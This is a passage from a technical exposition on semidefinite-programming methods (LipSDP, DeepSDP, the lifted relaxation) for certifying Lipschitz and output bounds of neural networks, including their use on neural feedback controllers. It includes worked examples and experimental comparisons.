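and the condition is ρ ≥ t. The smallest permitted value is ρ = 1, at t = 1. (The block is singular there, but −M is then the product vvᵀ with v = (1, −1, −1), which is positive semidefinite.) LipSDP thus certifies L ≤ 1, the true value, while the norm product is 2.

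Written out, the certificate is an identity that anyone can check by expanding it:

(Δx)² − (Δf)² = 2Δy₁(Δx − Δy₁) + 2Δy₂(Δx − Δy₂) + (Δx − Δy₁ − Δy₂)².

The neurons' slope constraints make the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the third term is a square, so the left-hand side cannot be negative. For example, when x moves from −2 to 2, Δx = 4, Δy = (3, 1) and Δf = 2. The left-hand side is 16 − 4 = 12, and the right-hand side is 6 + 6 + 0 = 12.

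The norm product also corresponds to a choice of T. For any network with one hidden layer and slopes in [0, 1], T = ‖W¹‖²I and ρ = ‖W⁰‖²‖W¹‖² satisfy the matrix inequality. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives the corresponding choice for any depth. The optimal LipSDP bound is therefore never worse than the norm product. For the small network, this choice is t = 2 with ρ = 4, although the condition ρ ≥ t allows ρ = 2 at t = 2.

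### Where the bound can exceed the true constant

Every equation in the proof is exact. The bound becomes looser when slope constraints replace the activation functions, and again when the S-procedure combines those constraints.

M(ρ, T) contains no biases, so networks that differ only in their biases get the same bound. If both hidden biases of the small network are 1, its two neurons cancel everywhere and the output is constantly 0. L is then 0, but LipSDP still gives 1. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, have a name for what remains once the biases are gone. Their "formal" Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

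‖W¹DW⁰‖

over all diagonal matrices D with entries in the slope interval, whether or not any input produces those slopes. The true constant is never larger than the formal one.

No bound from LipSDP can be smaller than the formal constant. If we replace the i-th activation function with a straight line of slope dᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of D, the new network satisfies the same slope constraints and has the same matrix M(ρ, T), so the theorem's bound also applies to it. The new network is affine and its Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖W¹DW⁰‖, so the bound must be at least this large.

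The S-procedure can add further slack, because one fixed set of weights has to work for every vector (Δx, Δy) at once. A network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons isolates the effect. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other, and let

g(x) = max(a₁·x, 0) + max(a₂·x, 0) + max(a₃·x, 0).

The three vectors add up to zero. Any one of them has length 1, and so does the sum of any two, so both the true and the formal constants are 1. By symmetry the best T is tI. The lower right block of −M is 2tI minus the all-ones matrix, which requires t ≥ 3/2, and the Schur complement gives ρ ≥ 3t/4. The best bound is therefore √(9/8), or about 1.06. (The norm product is about 2.12.)

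Wang and colleagues proved a limit on this second loss for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They showed that LipSDP with a separate weight for each neuron is then the dual of a known semidefinite relaxation, and that the relaxation exceeds the formal constant by a factor of at most √(π/2), about 1.25. Guaranteeing any smaller factor is NP-hard for a closely related matrix problem, so they expect it to be difficult to find a better estimate of the formal constant than LipSDP. The gap between the formal constant and the true one has no such limit, as the network with equal biases shows.

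### Several hidden layers

With more hidden layers the vector of changes is longer but the argument is the same. Stack the changes in the input and in the output of each hidden layer into one vector, Δ𝐱 = (Δx⁰, Δx¹, …, Δxˡ). Let A be the matrix that turns Δ𝐱 into the changes in all the neurons' inputs, W⁰Δx⁰, …, Wˡ⁻¹Δxˡ⁻¹, and let B be the matrix that picks out the changes in their outputs, Δx¹, …, Δxˡ. The condition becomes

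[A; B]ᵀ Q(T) [A; B] + diag(−ρI, 0, …, 0, WˡᵀWˡ) ⪯ 0,

where [A; B] is A stacked on top of B and Q(T) has the block rows (−2αβT, (α + β)T) and ((α + β)T, −2T). Multiplying by Δ𝐱 on both sides again gives the sum of the slope constraints plus ‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖², and the conclusion follows as before.

Each slope constraint links a layer only to the next one, so most of the matrix is zero. For two hidden layers with slopes in [0, 1], and with T₁ and T₂ holding the weights of the two layers, it is

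```
[ −ρI      W⁰ᵀT₁     0             ]
[ T₁W⁰     −2T₁      W¹ᵀT₂         ]
[ 0        T₂W¹      −2T₂ + W²ᵀW²  ]
```

This pattern, with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly beside it, is called block-tridiagonal. A general slope interval multiplies the off-diagonal blocks by α + β and adds −2αβWᵏᵀTₖ₊₁Wᵏ to the diagonal block for Δxᵏ. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) write the condition in this form and use repeated Schur complements to split it into an equivalent set of small inequalities, one per layer. Faster solution methods use this structure.

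The same derivation covers skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For a function of the form Hx + Gφ(Wx), the change in the output is HΔx + GΔy, so only the expression for ‖Δf‖² differs. The 2023 paper by Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues gives the resulting matrix, in which HᵀH, HᵀG and GᵀG replace the single block W¹ᵀW¹.

The full matrix has one row for every input and every hidden neuron, so it grows with width and depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses LipSDP with diagonal weights as the reference condition, but describes the matrix's growth with depth as the main drawback of LipSDP.

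### One weight per neuron or one per layer

LipSDP-Neuron is the program described so far, in which every hidden neuron has its own weight. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, so it has ℓ weights to choose instead of n, and T = tI in a network with one hidden layer. A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds weights for pairs of neurons, but the bounds it produces can be false.

Both valid variants give 1 for the small network, because its two neurons have weights of the same size. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

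f(x) = 0.1 · max(10x + 10, 0) − max(x − 1, 0).

ReLU satisfies max(10z, 0) = 10 · max(z, 0), so the function is unchanged and L is still 1. The matrices are now W⁰ = (10, 1)ᵀ and W¹ = (0.1, −1), and the norm product is √101 · √1.01 = 10.1.

For LipSDP-Layer, the lower right block of −M is 2tI − W¹ᵀW¹. Its smaller eigenvalue is 2t − 1.01, so t must be at least 0.505. W⁰ is orthogonal to W¹, since 10 · 0.1 − 1 · 1 = 0, so inverting the block along W⁰ again means dividing by 2t. The Schur complement condition is

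ρ ≥ 101t²/(2t) = 50.5t.

The minimum is 50.5 · 0.505 = 25.5025, so the LipSDP-Layer bound is √25.5025 = 5.05. This is half the norm product, as it was before the rescaling, but the bound is now five times too large.

LipSDP-Neuron still certifies a bound of 1, with T = diag(0.01, 1). The first neuron's input and output changes are both ten times larger, so its quadratic constraint is 100 times larger, and dividing its entry in T by 100 restores the original certificate. The same adjustment works for any positive scale factors in a ReLU network. LipSDP-Layer can adjust only for a factor common to the whole layer. If the factor in the example is c instead of 10, the norm product is c + 1/c and LipSDP-Layer gives half of that. Both bounds grow without limit as c increases, although the function stays the same.

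### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues compared LipSDP with the two other methods they knew of that gave nontrivial bounds for more than two hidden layers. One, which they call CPLip, comes from Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*. It uses the fact that ReLU is the average of the identity and the absolute value, max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2. With one hidden layer, the identity half contributes at most ‖W¹W⁰‖/2 to the network's Lipschitz constant and the absolute-value half at most ‖W¹‖‖W⁰‖/2, so

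L ≤ (‖W¹W⁰‖ + ‖W¹‖‖W⁰‖)/2.

This bound is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for the small network and 5.05 for the rescaled version, the same as LipSDP-Layer in both cases. Each further hidden layer doubles the number of terms, so five hidden layers give 32. Computing the bound therefore becomes impractical for very deep networks.

The other method, Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip, starts from the formal constant, the maximum over all patterns of slopes. To make the search manageable, it factors each weight matrix, maximizes over each layer of activations separately, and multiplies the maxima. With only one hidden layer there is nothing to separate, so SeqLip equals the formal constant, which is 1 for the small network. Finding each maximum exactly requires trying all on/off patterns, which Scaman and Virmaux did for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For wider layers they used gradient ascent. It came within 1%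 of the exact maximum wherever they could check, but it can stop below the maximum, so the result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

The test networks had five hidden layers and classified handwritten MNIST digits with over 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than CPLip and SeqLip. An incomplete search can only lower SeqLip's estimate, so the comparison may understate LipSDP-Neuron's advantage over SeqLip.

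Fazlyab and colleagues also measured solution times with the commercial solver MOSEK on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | LipSDP-Neuron (seconds) | LipSDP-Layer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 500 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 × 1,500 | 82 | 59 |
| 1 × 3,000 | 735 | 473 |
| 5 × 100 | 20 | 3 |
| 50 × 100, split | 87 | 26 |
| 500 × 100, split | 708 | 216 |

Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons multiplied the time for LipSDP-Neuron by about nine, slightly more than the factor of eight expected from cubic growth. At 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer has one weight to choose instead of 3,000, yet it took only about a third less time, presumably because the matrix is just as large. Since sharing one weight can make the bound much looser, LipSDP-Layer is a poor choice for a wide, shallow network. On the deep networks, it took about 70% less time.

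Fazlyab and colleagues could handle the deep networks in the table only by splitting them into five-layer pieces, bounding each piece separately and multiplying the bounds. The largest network has 50,000 hidden neurons, and its full matrix would take about 20 GB to store if the zeros were included. The pieces can be bounded in parallel, and the total time grows roughly in proportion to the depth.

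Splitting loosens the bound for the same reason that the norm product is loose. Multiplying two bounds allows for the worst case, in which the direction that the first piece stretches most is also the direction that the second stretches most. Cutting the small network between its ReLUs and its output weights gives two pieces with a true Lipschitz constant of √2 each, so the product is 2 again, even though each factor is exact. The unsplit program never gives a looser bound than the split one, because multiplying the first piece's certificate by the second piece's ρ and adding the second piece's certificate gives a valid certificate for the whole network. The losses also compound with each cut. A network of 500 layers in five-layer pieces has 99 cuts, and if each cut loosened the bound by 5%, the final bound would be about 125 times too large.

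Fazlyab and colleagues also used the bounds to compare networks. Two training methods designed to make classifiers robust to small input changes produced networks with lower Lipschitz bounds than standard training. Training against larger changes lowered both accuracy and the Lipschitz bound. Leaky ReLU networks had larger bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape when both were trained to 97% accuracy. This difference must come from the trained weights, because for fixed weights the narrower slope interval of leaky ReLU cannot raise the LipSDP bound.

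### The "naive lower bound"

Besides ranking the methods, Fazlyab and colleagues write in the 2019 paper that their bounds for the MNIST networks almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants. They didn't compute the true constants, but base this claim on how close the bounds are to ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound on L.

For ReLU networks, this quantity can exceed L. For example, it is 2 for max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), although L = 1. A slope of 2 would require both neurons to be active at the same time, which never happens.

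The norm ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖ is a lower bound on the formal constant and on every Lipschitz bound that LipSDP can certify. The identity function has slope 1, so it satisfies the [0, 1] slope constraints, and replacing every ReLU with the identity gives a network whose Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖. For max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), LipSDP therefore cannot certify a bound below 2, which is also the norm product. Fazlyab and colleagues cite Combettes and Pesquet as one source of the naive lower bound, but Combettes and Pesquet prove that ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖ is a lower bound on their own upper bounds on L, not on L itself.

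In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the naive lower bound ‖W¹W⁰‖ can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most 2. If x is far enough from the origin in a direction that isn't orthogonal to any nonzero row of W⁰, every neuron with nonzero incoming weights is on at exactly one of the points x and −x. The network's Jacobians at these two points therefore add up to W¹W⁰, so at least one of them has norm at least ‖W¹W⁰‖/2, which makes ‖W¹W⁰‖/2 a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

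The error can multiply with more layers. Chaining five copies of max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) gives a network with five hidden layers that computes x, so L = 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2⁵ = 32. The MNIST networks in the comparison also had five hidden layers. Nothing suggests that trained networks come near this extreme, but closeness to the naive lower bound does not rule it out.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that if ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖ and the LipSDP bound nearly coincide, no method that uses only the slope interval could do much better on those networks. The formal constant lies between the two, so the LipSDP bound must then be close to it. The two aren't always close, however. In 1,000 random networks that Combettes and Pesquet generated, with three weight matrices and layers of 8, 10, 6 and 3 units, ‖W²W¹W⁰‖ averaged 37% of the norm product, the formal constant 45%,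 and the CPLip bound 67%.

The naive lower bound ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖ is valid for some networks. It holds for a ReLU network if some input activates every neuron, because the network's Jacobian near that input is Wˡ⋯W⁰. It also holds for a tanh network without biases, because a zero input puts every neuron at zero, where tanh has slope 1. Combettes and Pesquet prove that ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖ is also an upper bound on L if no weight is negative. A ReLU network with nonnegative weights attains this bound at large positive inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖, which is easy to compute. Das and colleagues proved that if the first layer may have negative weights, computing L is still W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even when all later weights are nonnegative.

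For other networks, testing whether a LipSDP bound is close to L requires a lower bound that accounts for the biases. The simplest is the largest gradient found by sampling inputs, but sampling may miss the steepest region. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) offer a stricter test for the local constant around a given input. They check the bound from their semidefinite program using the program's dual, and the bound is exact if the test succeeds. The programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the researchers first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

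## From activation constraints to a bound on outputs

A bound on the outputs concerns one input at a time, unlike a Lipschitz bound, so it depends on the biases and the input set. DeepSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues for bounding output ranges, accounts for both by appending a constant 1 to the vector of inputs and activations. It combines quadratic descriptions of the input set, the activation functions and the claim about the output.

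### Describing the input set

A symmetric matrix P gives a valid description of an input set X if

(x, 1)ᵀP(x, 1) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

Each type of set has a family of valid matrices, and the solver chooses among them. For three common types, the family consists of all weighted sums of a few simple inequalities, with nonnegative weights.

| Input set | Inequalities | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Box: lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ | (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 | one per coordinate |
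| Ellipsoid: ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1 | 1 − ‖Ax + b‖² ≥ 0 | one |
| Polytope: hᵢᵀx ≤ gᵢ | (gᵢ − hᵢᵀx)(gⱼ − hⱼᵀx) ≥ 0 | one per pair of faces |

Boxes are the usual choice for images, where each pixel may change by at most ε. Multiplying the inequalities for different coordinates gives more quadratic constraints that hold on the box, but Fazlyab and colleagues found that adding them did not tighten the bounds.

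The products for a polytope hold inside it because both factors are nonnegative there, but they can also hold outside it. For the unbounded wedge x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, the only product is x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which also holds in the opposite quadrant. For a bounded polytope, the products together describe the set exactly.

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, x = c + Aλ with every λᵢ between 0 and 1. The zonotope can have far more faces than the cube has dimensions, so DeepSDP describes the cube instead, using the inequalities λᵢ(1 − λᵢ) ≥ 0. A matrix P is valid if its quadratic form, rewritten in terms of λ, is at least a weighted sum of the products λᵢ(1 − λᵢ) for every real vector λ. This condition is a linear matrix inequality in P and the weights.

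### The activations and the claim

For a ReLU with input z and output y, the exact description y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 contributes the sum

λy(z − y) + ν(y − z) + ηy ≥ 0,

where ν and η are nonnegative and λ may have either sign. Adding these sums over all neurons gives a quadratic form with a matrix Q. Smooth activation functions contribute their slope or sector constraints, plus bounds on their values, such as (1 − y)(1 + y) ≥ 0 for tanh. DeepSDP can also include constraints that couple pairs of neurons.

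The claim about the output is a quadratic inequality with a given matrix S:

(x, f(x), 1)ᵀS(x, f(x), 1) ≤ 0.

We can express the claim cᵀf(x) ≤ d, for example, by choosing S so that the left-hand side is 2(cᵀf(x) − d). If c has the entry 1 for another class, −1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, then setting d = 0 gives the claim that the other class never outscores the predicted one. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such claims, each with its own matrix inequality and weights.

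### The S-procedure and the matrix inequality

DeepSDP connects the three descriptions by the S-procedure, just as LipSDP combines slope constraints. In its general form, the S-procedure shows that a quadratic function q₀ is nonnegative wherever the quadratic functions q₁, …, qₘ all are, by finding weights τ₁, …, τₘ ≥ 0 with

q₀(v) − τ₁q₁(v) − … − τₘqₘ(v) ≥ 0 for every vector v.

The benefit is computational, because an eigenvalue computation can show that a quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere, while checking whether it is nonnegative on a region defined by other quadratic inequalities is NP-hard in general.

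Suitable weights may not exist even when the implication is true. Vladimir Yakubovich proved in the 1970s that this cannot happen with a single hypothesis q₁, provided that q₁ is positive somewhere. A neural network has at least one hypothesis per neuron, so his result does not apply here.

For a network with ℓ hidden layers, stack the input, the outputs of all hidden layers and the constant into v = (x⁰, x¹, …, xˡ, 1). The quantities in the three descriptions are all linear functions of v:

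- E_in v = (x⁰, 1)
- E_mid v = (inputs to all neurons, outputs of all neurons, 1)
- E_out v = (x⁰, f(x⁰), 1)

The biases sit in the last columns of E_mid and E_out, where they multiply the constant 1. Define M_in(P) = E_inᵀPE_in, M_mid(Q) = E_midᵀQE_mid and M_out(S) = E_outᵀSE_out. The theorem of Fazlyab and colleagues is that if

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

for some valid P and Q, then the claim holds for every input in X.

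To prove it, take any x in X, run the network on it, and form v from the resulting activations. Multiplying the matrix inequality by v on both sides gives

vᵀM_in(P)v + vᵀM_mid(Q)v + vᵀM_out(S)v ≤ 0.

The first term is nonnegative because x lies in X, and the second because the activations satisfy their constraints. The third term must therefore be at most zero, as claimed.

The matrix inequality is linear in the unknown weights in P and Q, so a semidefinite solver can search for weights that satisfy it. If none exist, the claim may still be true.

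### A certificate by hand

A single ReLU is enough to show the mechanism. To prove that max(x, 0) ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1], write y = max(x, 0) and v = (x, y, 1). Give the input constraint the weight 1/2 and the activation constraint y(x − y) ≥ 0 the weight 1, and set the other weights to zero. With the factor of 2 that DeepSDP's matrices carry, the three terms are

- input: 2 · ½ · (1 − x²) = 1 − x²
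- activation: 2 · 1 · y(x − y) = 2xy − 2y²
- claim: 2(y − 1) = 2y − 2

and they add up to

−x² + 2xy − 2y² + 2y − 1 = −(x − y)² − (y − 1)².

This is never positive, so the claim holds. It is zero only at x = y = 1, where the ReLU attains its maximum. The matrix of the sum has rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1).

The weights come from minimizing the bound. Replace 1 by an unknown d in the claim, let γ be the input weight, and give the activation constraint the weight 2γ, which turns out to be the best choice. After dividing by 2, the sum is

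−γ(x − y)² − γy² + y + γ − d.

Its largest value, at x = y = 1/(2γ), is γ + 1/(4γ) − d, so the certificate is valid whenever d ≥ γ + 1/(4γ). The smallest such d is 1, at γ = 1/2. Other weights give looser but still correct bounds. For instance, γ = 1 gives y ≤ 1.25.

The certificate never uses y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, so it proves the same bound for every function in the sector [0, 1], including tanh, whose maximum on [−1, 1] is only 0.76.

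### From half-spaces to polytopes and ellipsoids

The same minimization works for any network. Since d enters S linearly, the solver can treat it as another unknown and find the smallest d for which it can certify cᵀf(x) ≤ d. This inequality defines a half-space that contains the output range. Repeating the computation for several directions c and intersecting the half-spaces gives a polytope. The user must choose the directions in advance, and a high-dimensional output may need many of them for a close fit.

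An ellipsoid needs only one program. Describe it as the set of outputs y with ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1, where A is positive definite. Its volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the smallest certified ellipsoid minimizes −log det A, which is a convex function of A. The squared norm makes the matrix inequality quadratic in A and b, but a Schur complement restores linearity. Let N be the matrix, linear in A and b, for which Nv = Af(x) + b, and let R collect all the other terms. The condition R + NᵀN ⪯ 0 is then equivalent to

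the matrix with block rows (R, Nᵀ) and (N, −I) being negative semidefinite.

### Neurons that are always on or always off

Many ReLUs never switch between active and inactive over a limited input set, and interval arithmetic can identify some of them with little computation. If every input to a layer lies in a known interval, a neuron's weighted sum is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and those with negative weights are at their upper limits. The sum is largest when these limits are swapped. Applying the activation function to the smallest and largest sums gives the input intervals for the next layer.

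If a neuron's input is never negative, the constraint y ≥ z becomes y = z, and the constraint's weight ν may have either sign. If the input is always negative, the constraint y ≥ 0 becomes y = 0, and its weight η may have either sign. This extra freedom can make the bound much tighter.

Take f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) on [2, 10], where f is constantly 2. The neurons receive inputs in [3, 11] and [1, 9], so both are always on. With free weights there is an immediate proof that f(x) ≤ 2:

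2 − f(x) = −(y₁ − x − 1) + (y₂ − x + 1),

because both brackets are zero. If we ignore the intervals and use only the general constraints on each neuron, the best certified bound is 18/7, or about 2.57.

Input intervals also help with smooth activation functions. A tanh neuron whose input stays in [1, 2] lies in the sector from 0.48 to 0.77, instead of the sector from 0 to 1. Fazlyab and colleagues computed such intervals before solving the semidefinite program in all their experiments. Tighter intervals, for example from linear programming, would tighten the activation constraints further.

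### The lifted relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, had instead approached the same problem by trying to maximize a linear function of the output over the input set, using the same three conditions to describe each ReLU. They then "lifted" the problem to a larger space by introducing the matrix Z = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the products of two entries of v. This makes conditions such as y² = yz, which are quadratic in v, linear in Z.

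A matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Its bottom-right entry is 1 because the last entry of v is 1. Only the rank condition makes the problem nonconvex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

Every positive semidefinite Z with corner entry 1 is the average of vvᵀ for some random vector v whose last entry is 1. The relaxation therefore replaces a single input and its activations with a random vector that needs to satisfy the constraints only on average.

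For the small network on [−2, 2], where the true maximum of f is 2, let x be 1 + √3 or 1 − √3 with equal probability. The average of x² is exactly 4, so the input constraint holds on average even though 1 + √3 is outside the interval. Set y₁ = (x + 1 + √7)/2 and y₂ = 0. Then

y₁(y₁ − x − 1) = (7 − (x + 1)²)/4,

which averages to zero, and the other ReLU conditions also hold on average. The average of y₁ − y₂ is 1 + √7/2, or about 2.32.

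This mixture also limits DeepSDP. A certificate that f(x) ≤ d is an inequality that holds for every vector v, so it also holds on average over the mixture. The input and activation terms have nonnegative averages, so the average of y₁ − y₂ cannot exceed d. Therefore, no certificate built from the constraints on individual neurons can prove a bound below 2.32, and some weights achieve this value. All the slack comes from the S-procedure, because the constraints describe the input set and the two ReLUs exactly. Adding DeepSDP's constraint for the pair of neurons lowers the bound to 2.

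When DeepSDP and the lifted program use the same constraints, they are Lagrangian duals of each other, and DeepSDP's weights are the dual variables of the lifted program's constraints. Under mild conditions, their optimal values are equal. If a solver stops early, any feasible set of weights in DeepSDP still gives a valid bound, but a feasible Z that isn't optimal doesn't bound the largest output.

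DeepSDP adds constraints that couple neurons, support for activation functions other than ReLU, and ellipsoidal output sets. Raghunathan and colleagues emphasized bounds for hidden neurons more. They computed an interval [l, u] for each hidden activation y that feeds into a later layer and imposed (y − l)(u − y) ≥ 0. This keeps the average of y² close to the square of the average of y, which limits how far a mixture can spread.

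They tested the relaxation on three MNIST classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and were trained with methods designed for other certificates, one that keeps a bound on the gradient small and one that uses a linear relaxation. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples, without using any certificate. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify. The first row gives the share for which an attack succeeded, which is the lowest failure rate any correct certificate could achieve.

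| Method | Trained with gradient bound | Trained with linear relaxation | Trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Lifted relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The lifted relaxation worked on all three networks, whereas the older certificates worked only on networks trained to suit them. It also did better than each older certificate on the network trained for that certificate. The intervals for hidden neurons were essential, since without them the relaxation failed on more than 90% of the images. The relaxation took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program.

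### DeepSDP compared with exact and linear methods

Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with the lifted relaxation, a linear program, and mixed-integer programming, which is exact. For each depth, they generated 100 random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, and bounded the largest output when every input lies within 0.2 of 1. The table gives average bounds, with average running times in brackets. The linear program's running time was negligible.

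| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Lifted relaxation | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04 s) | 1.12 (0.8 s) | 1.13 (0.6 s) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (26 s) | 2.52 (8 s) | 2.74 (5 s) | 7.62 |
| 3 | not reported | 11.08 (34 s) | 12.21 (31 s) | 50.60 |
| 4 | not reported | 47.74 (79 s) | 54.15 (95 s) | 368.65 |
| 5 | not reported | 218.8 (165 s) | 266.3 (208 s) | 3,004.9 |

With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's average bound is 24% above the exact value, the lifted relaxation's is 34% above it, and the linear program's is almost four times too large. With five layers, the linear program's bound is nearly 14 times DeepSDP's. The semidefinite bounds grow more than fourfold with each layer after the second, but without exact values for the deeper networks, we can't tell how much of this growth is slack. These networks have random weights, and training can change the results considerably,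 as the linear program's 22% on the network trained to suit it shows.

### Networks as feedback controllers

One of the main uses of quadratic constraints is analyzing neural network controllers. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each control action by solving an optimization problem over the next several time steps. Since this can be too slow in real time, engineers sometimes train a network to imitate the solutions. The network is fast, but it may violate limits that MPC would have enforced.

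Fazlyab and colleagues studied such a controller for a system with two state variables,

x₁ ← 1.2(x₁ + x₂) + u, x₂ ← 1.2x₂ + 0.5u,

where the control u must stay in [−1, 1] and both state variables in [−5, 5]. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 1.2 per step or faster. They trained a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons on 6,284 MPC solutions. To enforce the limit on u, they clipped the network's output v to [−1, 1] with two extra ReLU operations:

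u = 1 − max(2 − max(v + 1, 0), 0).

Clipping thus becomes part of the network, and the same matrix inequality covers it.

They then looked for an invariant set, meaning a set that the state can never leave once inside. For a box in which both state variables lie between −ε and ε, DeepSDP bounds the states reachable from the box in one step. If that bound lies inside the box, the box is invariant. The largest box they could certify had ε = 0.65.

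This is small compared with the permitted range of 5, mainly because of the limit on u, not DeepSDP. From the corner (ε, ε), the next value of x₁ is 2.4ε + u, which is at least 2.4ε − 1. That exceeds ε when ε is above 1/1.4, or about 0.714, so no controller with this limit on u can make a larger box invariant.

An ellipse can suit the dynamics better than a box. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, looked for a positive definite matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx never increases from one step to the next. For a system x ← Ax + Bu, the change in V is

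xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x + 2xᵀAᵀPBu + uᵀBᵀPBu.

This is quadratic in (x, u) and linear in P, so the solver can search for P and the activation weights together. For the same system and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the solver could certify the condition on boxes up to ε = 0.669. The largest ellipse V(x) ≤ β inside that box is then invariant.

Other questions concern a whole manoeuvre, such as whether a vehicle reaches its goal without entering a forbidden region. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) answered them in *Reach-SDP* by applying the DeepSDP inequality once per time step. Each application certifies a set that contains the next state, and that set becomes the input set for the following step. Any slack carries over, so loose early bounds can make later ones too loose to be useful.

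Hu and colleagues verified two examples. In the first, a cart-like system with position and velocity as its state had to move from positions between 2.5 and 3 to within 0.25 of the origin in six steps, without its speed exceeding 1. The controller had 15 hidden neurons, and polytopes with eight fixed face directions were tight enough for the proof. In the second, a quadrotor model with six state variables had to reach a target region in one second, or ten steps. Its controller had 64 hidden neurons. They used ellipsoids for this example because good face directions for a polytope are hard to find in six dimensions.

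*Reach-SDP* applies to linear systems and requires solving a semidefinite program at each step. A follow-up, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), replaces the semidefinite program with a linear program to handle larger problems. It also allows for uncertainty in the dynamics and divides the initial set into smaller pieces to tighten the bounds.

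Stability concerns all future time, so a step-by-step computation can't settle it. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used sector constraints that hold near an equilibrium. They centred each sector on the neuron's input at the equilibrium, so the equilibrium need not be at the origin. They also covered systems whose dynamics are only partly known. The same tools can also help to design a controller. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses incremental quadratic constraints to derive matrix inequalities for the design, with some conservatism.

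Analyzing a system around an equilibrium requires knowing that the equilibrium exists and where it is. Biases and disturbances can move it or remove it. Incremental analysis avoids this requirement by comparing two trajectories of the same system. Its simplest version, the small-gain method, replaces the network with a Lipschitz bound, but this discards the direction in which the network's output drives the system.

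Consider x ← 0.9x − tanh(x). The Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1, so from gains alone we can conclude only that the gap between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per step. The slope constraint gives much more. With Δy for the change in tanh(x),

0.81(Δx)² − (0.9Δx − Δy)² = 1.8Δy(Δx − Δy) + 0.8(Δy)² ≥ 0,

so the gap shrinks by at least 10% per step.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* offers a compromise for deep controllers, for which the full matrix inequality becomes too large. A fast method for bounding Lipschitz constants first fixes the weights for all layers but the last. The remaining matrix inequalities couple the network to the system it controls. Their size depends on that system and the widths of the last two layers, but not on the network's depth. Solving parts of the problem alternately then improves the result.

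The paper measures performance by the incremental gain, a bound on how strongly a difference between two disturbances affects the output over time. In one synthetic example with 60 layers of 50 neurons, the full inequality gave a gain bound of 6.41, the reduced method 6.46 and the small-gain method 7.14. At 80 layers, solving the full inequality exhausted the memory of a 16 GB laptop. The reduced method still worked at 5,000 layers, where it gave a bound of 6.92, compared with 7.61 for the small-gain method.

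The paper also includes a spacecraft docking problem, in which a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a conventional controller. The thrusters' strength may be off by up to 5%. The certified gain from thrust disturbances to the spacecraft's position and velocity was 1.15 with the full inequality, 1.23 with the reduced one and 1.79 with small gain. Without disturbances, the full and reduced certificates also guarantee that any two trajectories approach each other. They do not guarantee that the trajectories settle at a fixed point, and the paper constructs a system with a time-varying uncertainty in which they never do. But if one trajectory converges, all the others converge to the same point.

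## Constraints that couple different neurons

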